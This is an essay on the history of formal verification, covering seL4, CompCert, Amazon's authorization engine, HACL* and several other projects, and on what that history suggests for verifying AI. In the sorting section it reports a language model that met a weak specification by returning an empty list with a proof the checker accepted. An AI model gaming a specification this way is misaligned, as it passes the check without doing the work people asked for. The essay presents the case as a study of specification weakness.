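# What the industrial history of formal verification predicts for verifying AI

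## What is formal verification, and what could its history tell us about AI?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or chip meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, with a machine checking each step of the proof. In testing, by contrast, engineers run the system on some inputs and compare the results with what they expected. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to Alan Turing in 1950 and notes that formal verification is still applied to only a tiny fraction of software, because it takes far more human labour than programming does.

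Since Turing, researchers have verified a modest number of systems, including an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a compiler (CompCert). Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, calls such projects "islands of success" in a field whose practical impact was otherwise very limited. Around 2014 Donaldson moved to fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing gives no guarantees, but it found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), even engineers who build medical devices and aircraft seldom use formal methods.

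AI has renewed interest in formal verification for two reasons. Some researchers want to prove that powerful AI systems are safe, since tests can miss the one input that causes a failure. Meanwhile, large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's AI assistants, have become good at writing proofs, which used to be the part that took the most work. It is an open question how much we can still predict from decades of industrial experience given these changes, and the answer depends on some distinctions that a very small program can illustrate.

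### A sorting program and its proof

Suppose a programmer wants a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns it in ascending order. The programmer first needs a specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. One plausible specification is that the output is sorted. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, from Software Foundations, defines "sorted" exactly with three rules: an empty list is sorted, a list with one element is sorted, and a longer list is sorted if each number is no larger than the one after it.

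A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order. A proof of that fact would be short and valid, but the program would be useless.

A second attempt might add that the output must have the same members as the input. This rules out the empty-list trick, but a program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], since both lists have the members 1 and 3 and no others. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on another sorting method, uses this version and describes it as intentionally a bit weak. Software Foundations and *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on the Lean language, both settle on a stricter condition. For a program f, they require that

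for every list x: f(x) is sorted, and f(x) is a permutation of x.

A permutation contains the same numbers the same number of times, in any order. With that clause added, only a program that sorts its input meets the specification.

The proof relies on how the program works, and in about a page it covers infinitely many lists. Insertion sort removes the first number, sorts the rest of the list, and puts the removed number back where it belongs. The main step is to show that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted. If the new number is no larger than the first element, it goes in front and nothing else moves. If it is larger, the first element stays first and the same reasoning applies to the remainder. Induction then shows that the program sorts lists of every length. It handles the empty list correctly, and if it handles every list of length n correctly, it also handles every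 list of length n + 1, because it sorts n numbers and inserts one more. A similar argument shows that the program neither loses nor duplicates a number.

People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). A small part of the program, called the kernel or proof checker, accepts or rejects the finished proof. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to audit completely. Mistakes by the person or program that found the proof do no harm, because the kernel rejects a bad step.

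The meaning of a proof still depends on some things being right, and together these are called the trusted base. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, lists what must be trusted even after its strictest checking procedure, including the soundness of Lean's logic, the absence of a bug that all the checkers share, and a theorem statement free of human error. For a program on a real machine, the trusted base usually also includes a model of the hardware, and often the compiler. The Lean chapter separates what a theorem means from whether it has a valid proof, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

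The empty-list program has appeared in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. A model wrote a program that returned the empty list, along with a proof, and the checker accepted it. No number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the condition are false for every number and the condition holds. The researchers inspected a small sample of successful outputs by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from a different language, so the fault was evidently not an isolated one.

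Two different gaps are at work here. The implementation gap is the difference between what a system does and what its specification says, and a proof closes it. The world gap is the difference between what the specification says and what people need in the real world, and a proof leaves it exactly as wide as before. Even the complete sorting specification has a world gap, since a program that took a year to sort ten numbers would satisfy it. (Software Foundations discusses the time and memory that insertion sort uses, and leaves those claims unproved.)

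De Moura's essay describes a more serious case, in which a cryptographic library's running time varies slightly with the secret key. Every output is correct and every test passes, but an attacker who times the operations can learn something about the key. If the specification requires constant running time, trying to prove that the library meets it exposes the flaw at once. People can therefore narrow the world gap by adding clauses to the specification, but they have to think of those clauses first. Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty once machines write the proofs.

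### Three families of method

Proof assistants are among the more laborious tools in formal verification. They let a user express an argument of any intricacy, including one about lists of unlimited length or programs that run forever. But somebody has to find the argument and spell it out in far more detail than a mathematician would put on paper. Donaldson adds that users never know how close they are to finishing, because a small flaw in a definition can force repairs throughout the proof.

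In model checking, the user describes a system and a property, and a tool automatically explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, which engineers find very useful. But the number of states can grow very quickly with the size of the system. Ten components with ten states each can combine in ten billion ways. Checking a sorting program exhaustively requires a limit on the lists, and even then there are 55,987 lists of up to six numbers drawn from 0 to 5, and about 2.6 billion of up to twelve. Researchers have found many ways to skip or merge states, but Donaldson judges that none of them removes this problem in general.

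The remaining family uses automatic solvers called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. An SMT solver takes a logical formula about things such as numbers and arrays, and looks for values that make it true. A verification tool writes a formula that describes a violation of the specification. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the specification holds. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer adds hints to the code, for instance that after i rounds of a loop the first i elements are in order, and the solver fills in the rest of the proof. When this succeeds, it takes much less work than using a proof assistant. But solvers rely on rules of thumb, and Donaldson describes proofs that fail after a change as trivial as renaming a variable. The families also overlap, because many model checkers call solvers internally.

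### What there is to verify in an AI system

The sorting proof followed the structure of the program, but a neural network has no comparable structure. A network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as text encoded as numbers, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation. To train the network, a program runs examples through it, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes a rule for what the network should do when a user asks about, say, mixing two medicines. Its response depends on billions of weights. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour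 comes from training in this way.

We can still state theorems about neural networks. As Donaldson points out, the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding text. But it has no parts with known purposes like those that let the sorting proof proceed step by step.

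"Verifying AI" can therefore mean quite different things. The most ambitious is proving something about the outputs of the trained model itself. A common example is robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, this means that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. This property is as exact as the sorting specification, but there is no agreed formula for "never helps anyone make a poison".

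Another target for verification is the software and hardware around the model: the operating system, the chips, and the programs that run the model and keep customers' data separate. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to prove that heavily optimised serving software computes the same function as the plain mathematical definition of the transformer. Success would rule out a class of crashes and leaks. It would not make the model's answers more accurate or safer, because a verified server would still deliver any dangerous answer the model produced.

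The last target is the code that AI writes. This code is an ordinary program, and it doesn't matter to the proof whether a student or a language model wrote it. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer AI-generated code with such a proof to handcrafted code.

The historical record may well predict different things for these targets. In the past, people verified programs and chips with written rules. The software around a model and the code a model writes are the same kind of thing, so past experience applies to them fairly directly. It applies to the trained model only by analogy, and the analogy could make verification look either easier or harder than it is.

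### The argument from history

The argument is that past successes shared certain features and projects without them mostly failed or never started, so verification should work for AI where AI has those features and disappoint where it lacks them. People who study the field most often credit four conditions. The successful systems had a small trusted core, which left little to prove, and a precise specification. They also had a stable interface to the rest of the world, which reduced proof maintenance, the work of repairing proofs after the system or the tools change. Finally, failure would have done enough damage to justify the expense of verification.

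How far this carries over depends on why the conditions mattered. Kleppmann's explanation is that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. Verification is worth its cost when p × L > C, where p is the probability of a failure that the proof would prevent, L is the loss from that failure, and C is the cost of the proof. Users often bear the loss, so the L that a developer cares about is smaller than the true one. On this account, a small core and a stable interface mattered because they kept C low. Proof automation, the production of proofs by machine, lowers C directly. If it lowers C far enough, the list of past failures becomes a poor guide to what comes next, because those failures happened when proofs cost more.

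More effort could not have overcome every obstacle, however, because without a specification there is nothing to prove. Donaldson, who is optimistic about AI-written proofs, says AI should help with long proofs, tool building and the shortage of experts. But he also says that "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller", and that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification. So for each condition, we have to ask whether it reduced the work a proof required or made the proof possible at all. The successes are also few, and researchers chose those targets partly because they looked feasible, so the record contains little evidence of what determined effort would have achieved elsewhere.

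People who know this history still disagree about what to do. One camp wants provable safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are, and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal sets out how such assurances might work. A second camp expects little from this approach because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that a proof about the real world would need. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this argument most directly. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* shares much of that scepticism and welcomes formally verified tools, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. A third group, which includes the formal-methods researcher Quinn Dougherty, would verify only the trained model's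 surroundings, not the model itself.

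## What did the successful projects have in common?

Donaldson counts seL4, CompCert and Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier among the field's successes. Amazon has since verified the engine that decides who may do what in its cloud. These four systems are technically very different, but in each case a team proved an exact claim about a limited piece of software, and the claim depends on assumptions that the proof does not check.

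### What the teams proved, and what they assumed

An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and shares it among all the other programs, so one bug in it can compromise the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel. It passes messages between programs, keeps their memory apart and checks their permissions, and it leaves almost everything else to software outside it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe a proof in layers. At the top is an abstract specification that covers everything a user's program can observe, including errors. Below it come a more detailed specification, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. The team proved that each layer refines the one above, meaning that it can do nothing the higher layer does not allow. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, then

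B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(detailed specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification).

Any property that holds for every behaviour of the abstract specification therefore holds for the binary too. The team could prove security properties about the specification, where the work was much easier, and carry them down to the binary. They proved integrity (no program changes data without permission), confidentiality (no program reads or infers another's data without permission) and availability (no program can take away another's resources). Confidentiality needed extra care on the way down because it compares different behaviours. The link to the binary also means that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

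The seL4 proofs rest on a model of the hardware that leaves out the processor's caches, the start-up of the machine and most details of devices such as the timer. The model also leaves out time, so the proofs do not rule out timing attacks. Anyone who builds a system on seL4 must set up permissions that meet the conditions of the security theorems.

There is some evidence that the assumptions are realistic. A programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, put seL4 into an autonomous Boeing helicopter and gave a team of attackers full control of a Linux system running on seL4. The attackers could not break out of the Linux system, although they had succeeded against the baseline versions of the programme's vehicles. But the engineers had also rearranged the software around the kernel, so the proof does not fully explain the result.

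CompCert translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. A mistake in that translation can mean that a proof about the source code does not hold for the compiled program. CompCert's developers proved that if the compiler accepts a C program whose behaviour is well defined, the output behaves in a way that the source program allows. To state this theorem, they had to define mathematically what C and the processor's assembly language mean, and the theorem depends on those definitions being right. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) lists parsing, assembling and linking among the steps outside the proof. The compiler has commercial users, including Airbus, and *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbus used it to improve the worst-case running time of some of its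 software by 12%.

Static Driver Verifier checks much narrower properties of many more programs. These programs are device drivers, which let Windows use hardware such as printers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of Windows XP crashes to driver bugs. The tool checks a driver's source code against more than sixty rules for interacting with the operating-system kernel. A typical rule of this kind is that a driver must not release a lock it does not hold. The tool grew out of a Microsoft Research project that began in early 2000 and drew on model checking and theorem proving (Ball, Cook and colleagues, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*).

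The method replaces the driver with a simplified program that keeps only a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the driver holds the lock, and then model-checks that program. When the tool finds a violation, it checks whether the real driver could behave that way. If not, it adds facts that rule out the false alarm and tries again. Donaldson notes that this loop can keep adding detail without ever reaching a proof. Because driver writers would run the tool themselves, its developers insisted that it be fully automatic and raise few false alarms. A driver that obeys all the rules may still print the wrong page, and the results depend on the tool's models of Windows and of the driver's surroundings.

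Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, write policies stating, for instance, that a certain user may read certain files, and an authorization engine applies these policies to allow or refuse each request. AWS says the engine handles more than 1.2 billion requests per second. The old engine had been in use for about a decade and had no formal specification. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues reconstructed one from the Java code and the documentation (*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*). They proved 52 properties they expected it to have, such as that one applicable rule denying a request overrides any number of rules allowing it. They then wrote a new engine in Dafny and proved that, for every input, each of its methods returns the same result as the matching function in the specification.

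The team separately tested whether the specification matched the old engine. Early tests on generated inputs found 13 differences. Later the team ran the new engine silently beside the old one on live requests and found 7 more. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine kept them, so the two could give different answers. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 live requests before replacing it in 2024, and it was about three times as fast.

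The team still has to trust the compiler they wrote to turn Dafny into readable Java, along with roughly 1,500 lines of unproved statements about Java's standard libraries. But all 7 late mismatches were errors or omissions in the specification, not faults in the tools or the proofs, so they belong to the world gap.

### Testing a verified compiler

If proofs work as their supporters expect, bugs should be rare in proved code and should cluster in the parts the proof leaves out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this unusually directly in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared a single number computed from the program's final variables. When the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified which.

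This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose among options in 52 more, so two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that relies on any of these behaviours. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code when given valid programs. Most of the reports concerned GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. The table compares the locations of bugs in GCC and LLVM with those in CompCert.

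| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 | 6, all in unverified code |
| Middle end (optimizes the program) | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end (produces processor instructions) | 17 | 74 | 2, from a gap in the processor's definition |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 | a handful of crashes |

One of CompCert's six front-end bugs involved a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The test is always true, but CompCert's output evaluated it as false because CompCert failed to treat the comparison as signed. The two back-end bugs arose because the formal definition of PowerPC assembly language set no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that does not exist. The assembler rejected it, so nobody ran a faulty program without knowing.

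CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. In early 2011, Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing the development version and found no case in which it generated incorrect code.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because CompCert handles a subset of C, and Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions. But simplicity alone doesn't explain the result. Yang and colleagues also found that TCC, a compiler that does hardly any optimization, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM. So the proof itself is probably the main reason CompCert's middle end was so reliable.

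### From the cases to four conditions

Huang and colleagues have collected a wider set of cases. They looked for deployed systems that somebody had mathematically proved to have properties their requirements call for. They counted a system as deployed if it was publicly available or if there was strong evidence that several users had it in production. A literature search and a questionnaire led to 65 candidates, of which 32 qualified. The researchers confirmed that 21 of these were still active and analysed 11 in detail.

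Many of the 32 projects are software that other software relies on, such as compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. Most of the rest control aircraft, trains or nuclear plants. Huang and colleagues judge that the easiest systems to verify have sophisticated internals but simple inputs and outputs, while systems with many outside interactions suffer more from frequent change. They found no verified graphical user interface beyond research prototypes. They name cost as the main obstacle to wider use, and observe that the early industrial projects were in areas where errors do enough harm to justify the cost.

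Together, the survey and the landmark cases support each of the four conditions, though the survey does not list them. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C and is meant to let people run unverified software safely beside critical software, which is why a small trusted core is valuable. The claims for CompCert and Static Driver Verifier fit in a sentence or a short list of rules. Simple inputs and outputs help keep an interface stable. In all four landmark cases, a failure could bring down an aircraft, crash a customer's computer or expose a customer's data.

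Donaldson's account of why formal methods otherwise had so little impact helps to explain why these features mattered. He describes four problems of scale:

- Proofs are far longer than the code they cover.
- Automatic algorithms run into state spaces that are too large to explore.
- Tools that work on simplified languages cannot cope with the libraries, macros and build systems of real software.
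- Few teams have the expertise, and those that do find it hard to divide a proof among their members.

A small core and a narrow specification make the problems of proofs and algorithms easier, and someone is willing to pay for the tools and experts because a failure could be costly.

Donaldson's own project, GPUVerify, came close to succeeding. Its goal was to prove automatically that a graphics processor program has no data races. A graphics processor runs one short program in thousands of parallel threads. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order of the accesses. Since a race involves exactly two threads, the tool checked an arbitrary pair and made cautious assumptions about what the others might do. It generated many candidate facts about each loop, discarded those it could not prove, and passed the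 resulting problem to an SMT solver.

GPUVerify handled most programs in real benchmark collections and found several real races, but its users could not predict when it would work. If the guesses about a loop were inadequate, the tool reported a possible race that at first looked just like a real one. Switching solvers could change the running time drastically, and simplifying the problem sometimes made it much slower to solve. Programs in which threads rely on data written by other threads caused false alarms. Donaldson concludes that GPUVerify was limited by the unpredictability of automated reasoning, not by the size of the programs.

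When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether the compiler could be trusted. An undergraduate in his group adapted Csmith to find out, and the new tool found more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics processors, with no false alarms. Donaldson then turned to compilers for graphics effects. Their specification is so loose about numerical precision that a program has no single correct image, and he considered formal verification against it infeasible. Instead he altered programs in ways that shouldn't visibly change the image, then compared the images from the original and altered versions. This exposed bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that his group tested, and Google bought the resulting company in 2018.

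Here is how the five verification projects score on the four conditions. Several of the scores are debatable, especially those for stability.

| Project | Small trusted core | Crisp specification | Stable interface | High cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes: about 8,700 lines of C | Yes: written by the team | Mostly: general mechanisms serve many uses, though features grow | Yes: aircraft, military systems |
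| CompCert | Yes: one compiler, though some stages are unproved | Yes: output preserves the program's meaning | Yes: C and processor instructions change slowly | Yes: aircraft software |
| Static Driver Verifier | Partly: one driver at a time, with a model of Windows | Yes: over sixty rules | Mostly: Microsoft controls the interface | Yes: most Windows XP crashes |
| Amazon's engine | Yes: about 2,750 lines of Dafny | Not at first: the team reconstructed it | Partly: old behaviour must persist while features are added | Yes: access to customers' data |
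| GPUVerify | Yes: one short program at a time | Yes: no data races | Partly: it relied on threads synchronizing in one particular way | Usually low |

GPUVerify's specification was as precise as Static Driver Verifier's, and its targets were at least as small. The clearest difference in the table is in the consequences of failure. Driver crashes hurt Microsoft's own product, so the company had good reason to fund models of Windows and work to reduce false alarms. But driver rules may also be easier for automated tools to check than data races, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

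### How strong is the inference?

A feature that successful projects share need not have caused their success. To learn how much a small core improves the odds, for example, we would have to know how common small cores are among failures too. The relevant quantity is the ratio

P(feature | success) / P(feature | failure).

If 90% of successful projects had a small core and so did 90% of failed ones, having a small core would not help predict success. The published record gives a rough idea of how common small cores were among successful projects, but almost no idea of how common they were among failed ones. Huang and colleagues warn that papers usually report successful efforts, and their own criteria exclude systems that never reached users. They add that researchers abandoned a large percentage of the systems in the initial selection, either during or soon after completion, because the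 work was purely for research.

Teams also designed their systems to be easier to verify. Amazon's engineers first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable data poorly, so they wrote a new engine in a language designed for proof. The seL4 team chose mechanisms general enough that new uses of the kernel would need no new proof. Huang and colleagues report that some teams, including the one behind the Eurofighter's flight-control software, left out functions rather than depend on unverified code. A team may therefore create a small core because it intends to verify the system. This mainly helps people who are free to redesign their system.

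We can say more about whether the conditions are necessary, since a single success without one of them shows that the condition is unnecessary. The survey lists about 250,000 lines of code for an air-traffic control system at NATS, the British air-traffic service, and 350,000 for a Lockheed transport aircraft, so a verified system need not be small. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, analysts worked through the reactor protection software one procedure at a time. Perhaps total size matters less than whether the code divides into small pieces with their own specifications.

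Projects can also succeed without high stakes. CoCon, a verified system, manages paper reviewing for academic conferences. Stability is not required either, since Amazon verified its engine in order to change it more quickly and safely, although existing customers' results had to stay the same. Only a specification is indispensable, and the Amazon case shows that it need not exist when the project starts.

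The record is better evidence about where verified systems fail. A bug in CoCon's web interface, which the proof did not cover, made privacy violations possible. CompCert's wrong-code bugs and Amazon's late mismatches also lay outside what the proofs covered. The team behind Ironclad Apps, a set of verified network applications, found a bug in the verification tools. The CompCert result is especially informative because it depends less on which projects people chose to publish. Yang and colleagues gave verified and unverified compilers the same kind of test, and could compare proved and unproved parts of the same compiler.

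None of these systems is built around a learned component. Huang and colleagues list software for machine learning and AI among the areas missing from their survey, so nobody has yet tested the four conditions on AI systems, where people now most want to apply them.

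## Where did their specifications come from?

Only one of the four conditions, having a specification, proved indispensable. The successful teams got their specifications in five main ways. Some adopted a published standard or a mathematical definition, and some settled for properties that any program should have. Others worked out requirements with engineers who knew the domain, or built a prototype they could run.

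### Standards and mathematical definitions

A processor can store only a limited number of binary digits, so it has to round numbers like 1/3. Manufacturers used to do this in different ways, and the same program could give different results on different machines. In 1985 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 754, a standard for this rounded arithmetic, known as floating-point. It requires a divider to return the number it would get by working out the exact quotient and then rounding once:

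divide(a, b, m) = round(a / b, m).

Here a and b are ordinary numbers that the processor can store, b is not zero, and m is one of the standard's rounding modes. In the usual mode, the processor rounds to the nearest number it can store. If two are equally near, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

In the mid-1990s J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a proof assistant called ACL2 to prove a theorem of this form about the division routine in AMD's K5 processor. The routine looks up a rough value of 1/b in a table, improves it in steps and assembles the quotient from partial results. None of that appears in the specification. They had to define rounding formally, but they did not have to decide what a correct quotient was, because a committee had settled that years before. The specification is easy to check on examples, since anyone can compute an exact quotient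 with slower arithmetic and compare. But it covers only a single division, and a long calculation can lose accuracy as the rounding errors add up.

Cryptographic algorithms begin as mathematical definitions, which their designers publish so that others can try to break them. *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, looks back on a project that relied on such definitions. Microsoft Research started Everest in 2016, with partners at INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, to build verified replacements for the software that secures web traffic. Its best-known product is the cryptographic library HACL*, and Firefox and the Linux kernel now include verified cryptographic code from the project.

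One algorithm in HACL*, Poly1305, computes a short tag that reveals whether anyone has tampered with a message. It works with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p = 2^130 − 5. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, specify its arithmetic in six lines. Addition, for instance, is

add(a, b) = (a + b) mod p,

which means the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Real processors have no 130-bit numbers, so the fast code splits each number into three pieces and treats them as

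b₀ + 2^44 · b₁ + 2^88 · b₂.

To add two numbers, the code adds the matching pieces and puts off carrying. This saves time, but a piece can overflow if the code carries too late. Carrying mistakes were the leading cause of wrong results in the cryptographic code of the widely used OpenSSL library. The HACL* proof shows that the fast code agrees with the simple definition for every input.

The 2017 version of the library had 801 lines of specification, 22,926 lines of code and proof, and 7,225 lines of resulting C. The specification was about a ninth as long as the C code, short enough for an expert to read in full. The HACL* team wrote it from the published standards, compared it with them by eye, ran it on the standards' own test cases, and proved facts about it, such as that two versions of one cipher's specification always give the same result. They could run the specification because it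 is itself a program, though a slow one. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs for two other algorithms, whose specifications are also runnable and are written in a language designed for cryptographers. Those proofs do not show that the algorithms are hard to break.

Formalizing a published standard can still take a lot of work. Everest also formalized ASN.1, a language for describing data formats, including the format of websites' security certificates. The official description runs to several hundred pages across four documents, and the formal version came to about 6,700 lines. The researchers tested it on nearly 20,000 real certificates and revocation lists. Standards can also contain mistakes. TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web connections, was still a draft when Everest began, and Ahman and colleagues report that their analysis exposed several problems,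 which the standard's authors fixed before publication.

### Properties that every program should have

Some specifications don't depend on a program's purpose. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot's group in Paris began developing in 2001, checks that a C program never divides by zero, reads outside an array or produces a number too large to store. In 2003 it proved this automatically for the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C.

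For each variable, Astrée computes a range that is certain to contain every value the variable can take. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10. Then x − 5 lies between −5 and 5, and since that range includes 0, the tool warns about the expression 1/(x − 5). If the program performs the division only when x is at least 6, the range of x − 5 shrinks to between 1 and 5 and the warning disappears. The method does not miss errors of the kinds it covers, but it can warn about errors that could never happen. Much of the group's work went into describing values more precisely, so that engineers would not have to investigate thousands of false alarms.

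Nobody had to write a specification specifically for the A340's software. The list of forbidden operations came mostly from the definition of the C language, and Airbus needed to add only facts about the program's surroundings, such as the range of values a sensor can send. Those facts need checking, because a wrong range would undermine the result. Avoiding the forbidden operations is also far from enough to ensure that the aircraft behaves correctly, since a program that avoids them all could still move the rudder the wrong way.

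Even so, these modest properties cover a large share of real faults. Zinzindohoué and colleagues count 11 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in its core cryptographic code between 2016 and their 2017 paper. Six were memory errors, which a specification of this kind would rule out, three leaked secrets through timing, and two were wrong calculations. Ahman and colleagues also found that industry valued proofs that removed a whole class of vulnerabilities from one component, even without a guarantee for the entire system.

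### Requirements and prototypes

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 as the city's first driverless line. No standard defined what its control software should do. The supplier, Matra Transport International, had to formalize the requirements it had agreed with RATP, the city's transport operator. It used the B method for the safety-critical parts.

In B, engineers begin with an abstract machine, which consists of some variables, a condition that must always hold (the invariant) and a set of operations. The invariant might be that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track. For an invariant I and an operation S that may run only when P is true, the tool requires a proof of

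I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I.

In words, if I and P hold before the operation, I still holds afterwards. The engineers then replace the machine with more and more concrete versions and prove that each is consistent with the one before. They stop when a version is simple enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code, which was Ada for line 14. An abstract operation should state what its result must satisfy and leave open how to compute it, because otherwise the proof compares the program with a copy of itself.

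According to the mailing-list post *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, line 14 had about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code. The B models, including intermediate versions, came to more than 110,000 lines. In another industrial project that used B, the abstract machines took about 50,000 lines and the final versions 45,000. So a B specification can be as long as the program, and it is much harder to check by reading than the few hundred lines behind HACL*. The proofs show that the versions agree, but people still had to compare the most abstract one with the written requirements and test the finished software.

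The same post breaks down the work on a later project, New York's Canarsie line. Writing the requirements formally took 28 person-months. Refining them into code, doing the proofs that needed human help, and functional testing took 9 person-months each. If these figures are typical of B projects, people spend about three times as long working out what to prove as proving it. The work in Paris seems to have lasted. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the original software still controls the trains after the line's recent extension, though the company sells the main tool for the B method and so is not a neutral source.

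The seL4 team instead wrote a working model of the kernel before the real one. The operating-system developers wrote the model in Haskell, a language whose programs are fairly easy to reason about mathematically. They connected it to a simulated processor and ran ordinary programs on it to find out whether the design was usable before anyone tried to prove anything. A tool then translated the Haskell program into the proof assistant Isabelle, where it became the detailed specification in the middle of the proof chain. The team's proof specialists wrote the abstract specification above it by hand.

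The Haskell program had about 5,700 lines and the abstract specification about 4,900, compared with 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues point out that neither the Haskell program nor its translation has to be correct, because the final theorem connects the abstract specification to the binary code. An error in the abstract specification would still matter, but the security proofs can expose some of these errors. For example, the proofs would fail if the specification let a program read data without permission.

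Proving that the two levels matched also improved the specifications. During the proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. Roughly half corrected mistakes in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

| Case | Who wrote the specification | Length beside the code | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's divider | A standards committee; the proof team made it formal | One equation, plus definitions of the number format and rounding | Committee review; exact arithmetic on examples |
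| HACL* | Cryptographers and standards bodies; the library's team made it formal | 801 lines for 7,225 lines of C | Comparison by eye, test cases, proofs about the specification |
| A340 flight control | Mostly the designers of C; engineers added facts about the surroundings | Almost nothing for 132,000 lines of C | Review of those added facts |
| Paris line 14 | Matra's engineers, from requirements agreed with RATP | B models longer than the 86,000 lines of code | Review against the written requirements; tests |
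| seL4 | The kernel's developers and proof specialists | About 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C | Running the prototype; security proofs |

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Careful checking does not always catch a bad specification or a bad assumption about the world outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such mistakes in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The protocols that coordinate the servers are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can crash at any moment.

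The researchers read the code and the specifications, and fuzzed the systems by disturbing the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
- 3 were in the verification tools.
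- 2 were in specifications.
- None were in the protocols, although the researchers looked for protocol bugs specifically, in a search that lasted more than eight months.

One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the server has to recognize duplicates or it may carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's program did recognize them, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission. In their understanding, linearizability, the guarantee they were aiming for, did not include handling duplicates. So even experts can disagree about what a standard term requires.

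The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post announcing a new photo can also see the photo. By mistake, it checked for the post instead, at a point it could reach only if the post was there, so the check could never fail.

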